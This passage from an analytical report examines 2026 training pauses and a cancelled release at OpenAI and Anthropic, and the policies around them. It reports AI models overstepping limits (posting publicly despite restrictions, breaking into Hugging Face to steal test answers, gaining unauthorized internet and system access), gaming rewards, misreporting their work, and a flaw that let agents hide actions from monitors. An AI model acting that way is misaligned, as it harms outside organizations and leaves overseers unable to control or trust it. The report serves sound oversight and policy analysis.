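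Amodei wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He explicitly did not propose a halt to training. He committed Anthropic to the embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Mowshowitz reports that neither company has fully kept its promise, because both also want to protect their intellectual property. In the example above, this shortfall would lower the chance of detecting a cheater.

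Agreements between companies have legal limits too. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination would need government support, presumably because competitors who agree to slow down could violate antitrust law. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

On September 29, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. These could help verify a pause, but the accord does not commit the companies to pause, and nobody can enforce it in court. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes it as the companies' commitment to police themselves.

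On November 30, both leading developers asked for firmer rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared standards that would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. OpenAI prefers to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

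Perplexity is easier to measure than danger, but developers can compare their figures only if they use the same text and count words the same way. It also doesn't reflect some changes in risk. A model with access to the internet and a company's passwords can do more damage than an identical model without them, although both have the same perplexity. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

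In his November essay, Amodei called for legislation that would let regulators block the release of models they found too dangerous and would limit companies' use of AI to speed up AI research, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic has already adopted a small version of such a limit, a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. Unlike the delays in the RSP, this wait does not appear to depend on what rivals do.

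Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This conditional pause commitment does not specify a trigger, and Mowshowitz asks how Amodei would find out that the condition was true. He also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant developer. Better verification could answer Amodei's objection only if he would support such a pause, since the objection would then be mainly about coordination.

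## Training pauses and a cancelled release in 2026

The written commitments leave most of the decision to the developer, so developers' actions are better evidence of when they will stop. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some training or testing, and OpenAI canceled the release of a model. The companies made these decisions themselves and didn't name the person or body responsible in their public accounts.

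Most of these stops affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The tasks take place in "environments", which may let the model write code or use other software. A model can therefore do damage outside the company before anyone decides to release it.

| | OpenAI's long-running model | OpenAI's summer pause | Anthropic's August pauses | OpenAI's September pause | GPT-6.1 Astra |
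|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | Before July; disclosed July 20 | From July; disclosed August 7 and 18 | August; disclosed August 31 | September 20; disclosed September 25 | Reported September 28 |
| **Trigger** | Unauthorized actions during use by staff | The attack on Hugging Face, then Astra's possible Critical capability | Unauthorized access to real systems during tests | A model's unauthorized internet access | Poor results on honesty and staying within scope |
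| **What stopped** | Staff access | RL on models meant for deployment, the largest planned run and some Astra work | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models and higher-risk RL environments | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | Release |
| **What continued** | Presumably work on other models | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Other training | Presumably customers' use of released models | Work on the same base model |
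| **Duration** | Not published | Two weeks; until August 28 for the largest run | Several weeks, and longer for some environments | 11 days | Permanent for this version |
| **Published condition for resuming** | None beforehand | Working safeguards and more evidence of alignment | None beforehand | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards | None |
| **Published threshold** | None cited | Cited for Astra only | None cited | None cited | None cited |

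### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI gave some staff access to an unreleased model that could work on a single problem for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model acted outside its limits. In one case, it was told to post results only to an internal channel, but it got around its restrictions and posted them on a public website. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behavior, so the company cut off staff access to the model.

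OpenAI quickly closed the public post without deleting anything of value, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. This was harmless, though if the model had posted private data, ending its access afterwards would not have recovered the data.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews a model's whole sequence of actions, then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using, which timed out before it ran. A severity rating based on the attempt rather than the outcome might have been higher.

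The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This is convenient when the alert is false, but a user who wants the result has a reason to dismiss the alert. Someone who doesn't need the result would judge serious alerts better.

### The summer pause and the Critical threshold

OpenAI stopped much more work after the attack on Hugging Face in July. It first halted work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Smaller runs continued, partly to test the new safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* calls the pause "narrower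 than the word implies". It also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the decision wasn't about a single incident. He said the company's most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while improving faster than it expected.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Of the five stops, this is the only one for which a company cited a published threshold. OpenAI acted before it knew whether Astra had crossed that threshold, which is sensible when nobody has measured the risk yet.

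OpenAI's framework committed the company to halt further development of Critical models until it had specified adequate safeguards, but Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra. It restarted the largest run, for future versions of Astra, on August 28. Four days later, it designated Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. The commitment therefore never stopped work on a model OpenAI had already designated as Critical.

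Some AI safety experts thought the commitment should have applied earlier. They told Fortune (2026) in July that the models that attacked Hugging Face may already have crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's framework counts a model as Critical if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, which is the ability OpenAI later cited for Astra. A model also counts as Critical if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish. A single attack cannot show the first ability, but it might meet the second condition. While taking a cybersecurity test, the models exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Whether this meets the second condition depends largely on how well protected Hugging Face was, and OpenAI makes that judgment. The answer affects how long a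 pause has to last, because OpenAI should wait until its safeguards meet the Critical standard if the framework requires the pause, but can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

OpenAI's evidence for releasing Astra included a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack. With its cyber safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tests. If there were 50, zero attempts would show only that Astra's rate was below 6 percent (3 ÷ 50), with about 95 percent confidence. In separate tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still didn't refuse about 1 request in 12, so OpenAI relies on other safeguards too.

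### Anthropic's narrower pauses

On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests in an outside company's environment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident on August 4. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own cyber evaluations. It also suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

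By August 31, Anthropic had resumed both kinds of evaluation and most RL. It had added a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It had also asked outside testers to check before every evaluation that their test environments were sealed. Some RL environments stayed off until staff could review them by hand or install a better monitor.

Earlier in the month, on August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic had probably already suspended some of its RL environments by then. Its pause was smaller than OpenAI's, so the claim may not have been false, but few readers would have guessed that Anthropic had paused anything.

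Anthropic also disclosed two earlier interventions. In February, it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs of reward hacking, which means earning rewards without doing the task properly. In April, it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and reinstated them only after fixing them. Neither intervention followed a known attack on anyone outside the company.

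Some evidence supports targeting faulty environments instead of stopping all training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, and in simulations the model attacked other organizations' systems to get a better score. Before this extra training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree. But Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about its real environments as false alarms. A similar mistake could defeat OpenAI's rule that staff should pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

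The clearest use of conditions set in advance was in Anthropic's product engineering. That spring, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its earlier work. Anthropic didn't publish the criteria, but it could have used the same approach for its August pauses by deciding at the outset what would allow each environment to restart.

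### The September pause

OpenAI announced a second training pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. Officials said the agents had obtained no nonpublic information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Those incidents did not directly cause the pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped training after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI noticed the problem on September 20.

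This was OpenAI's broadest pause of the year, although the event that led to it was less serious than the one in July. Altman said at the time that the attack on Hugging Face was still the most severe event the company had seen. OpenAI seems to have become more willing to pause, perhaps because it had learned from July or because lawmakers were watching more closely.

OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. Nobody outside the company could check whether it had met that condition, because the condition depended on OpenAI's confidence and did not specify the safeguards.

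OpenAI tested its repairs by having teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors, which OpenAI fixed. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, the company also decided to train frontier models without live internet access and now uses stored web pages instead. Training and internal use resumed on October 1.

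Finding and fixing flaws is useful, but it cannot show that none remain. Suppose a system has 10 flaws and testers have an independent 80 percent chance of finding each one. They will miss two on average, and the chance that they find all 10 is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Cutting off internet access helps because an agent that exploits a remaining flaw should face another barrier.

In the tests, OpenAI found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting them. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or routes that the monitors would detect but staff might not close in time.

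The evaluators METR and Redwood Research gave limited reassurance. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, they had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, so outsiders had no chance to question it before training resumed.

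### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models in the September training pause. It did so because the model performed worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

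OpenAI did not cite a threshold from its Preparedness Framework, but the decision fits its promise, made after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. This time, OpenAI acted on its test results before the model reached customers.

OpenAI lost less by canceling the release than it would have by abandoning the project. It hopes to give the same base model more RL and use it for later GPT-6 models, and it had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier. Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users. If so, OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to cancel, and the case is weak evidence of what it would do with a dangerous model that users wanted.

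### The pauses under the cessation provision

The cessation provision would clearly have supported a stop after the attack on Hugging Face. The models had attacked real organizations, Hugging Face and, according to Fortune (2026), four other services, and the same faults could have led to further attacks. The provision also fits Anthropic's pauses if the unauthorized access counts as severe harm. It is harder to apply to the September incident, which OpenAI contained, or to the long-running model's public post, because in both cases OpenAI stopped work because of a warning, before any known severe harm.

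NIST's wording covers both development and deployment, but none of the five decisions stopped both completely. The summer pause left smaller training runs going, and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra affected only its release. A company that continues some work may still be following the provision, because engineers need to run some tests to repair a model. It fails to follow the provision if it uses the remaining work to continue the dangerous activity in smaller pieces. A useful announcement would therefore identify which continuing runs the company needs for repairs and which it considers safe.

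The conditions for restarting were weakest. OpenAI said in August that it wanted more evidence of alignment before starting its largest run, but it wrote the detailed requirements during the pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the time. New requirements may be better than old ones, since the attack had exposed gaps, but a company that writes them while an expensive run is waiting has a reason to choose ones it can soon meet.

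### Voluntary restraint or a response to harm

The pauses are evidence that voluntary restraint can work. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped valuable work without a court order, and both used the time to make substantial repairs. OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news analysis. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes OpenAI, praised it for canceling GPT-6.1 Astra and for doing so openly. Scripps News later reported that Anthropic was also pausing the release of advanced models.

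A less favorable interpretation is that the companies acted after harm, stopped only part of their work and judged the results themselves. The first criticism applies to the summer pauses, and Anthropic acknowledged in September that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. But that criticism does not fit GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back before customers could use it, and it fits the September pause poorly.

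The companies' control over the decision is a more serious problem, because it affects all five cases. They decided what counted as a warning, how much work to stop, when their repairs were good enough and when to tell the public. OpenAI disclosed the pause of its long-running model only after restoring access, and Anthropic disclosed its February rollback six months later.

The published cases also leave out times when a company saw a similar warning and continued. Five stops would be an excellent record out of five serious warnings but a poor one out of 50. Companies could make their records easier to judge by reporting how many high-priority alerts they received and how many led to a pause.

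The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day halts lasted 25 days in total, so a rival that kept working could have gained less than a month on it. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether either company would accept a delay of six months or a year.

### OpenAI's rules for future training runs

OpenAI proposed firmer rules on September 28, while that month's pause was still in effect. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and accepts that AI developers cannot yet match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

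Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the process would work:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another employee writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the team responds.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
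4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
5. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI activates a plan to pause every affected run.

The individual veto is an improvement over a process in which safety staff only advise the chief executive. A run needs the agreement of all three reviewers, so one reviewer's doubts are enough to stop it. But all three work for OpenAI, and the leaders responsible for a run may still have promised its results to others. OpenAI would try to offset this by holding those leaders accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews.

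The automatic pause also leaves people less discretion than the August rule did, but only if nobody acknowledges the alert. An employee could acknowledge it and let the run continue while investigating. For alerts about critical security boundaries, it would be safer to pause the run first and require a second person to approve the restart.

OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. In November, it presented pausing training and holding back models as part of how it manages risk. That gives future reviewers a stronger basis for refusing to proceed, but OpenAI can still change the rules.

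The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July after the attack on Hugging Face, would require AI companies to keep a working way to switch off, slow down or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. This requirement resembles MANAGE 2.4 in the AI RMF. The bill would help if a company had no reliable way to stop a model, but OpenAI and Anthropic were able to stop theirs in 2026. A law that also specified when companies must stop a model, and who must approve a restart, would address more of the problems with these pauses.
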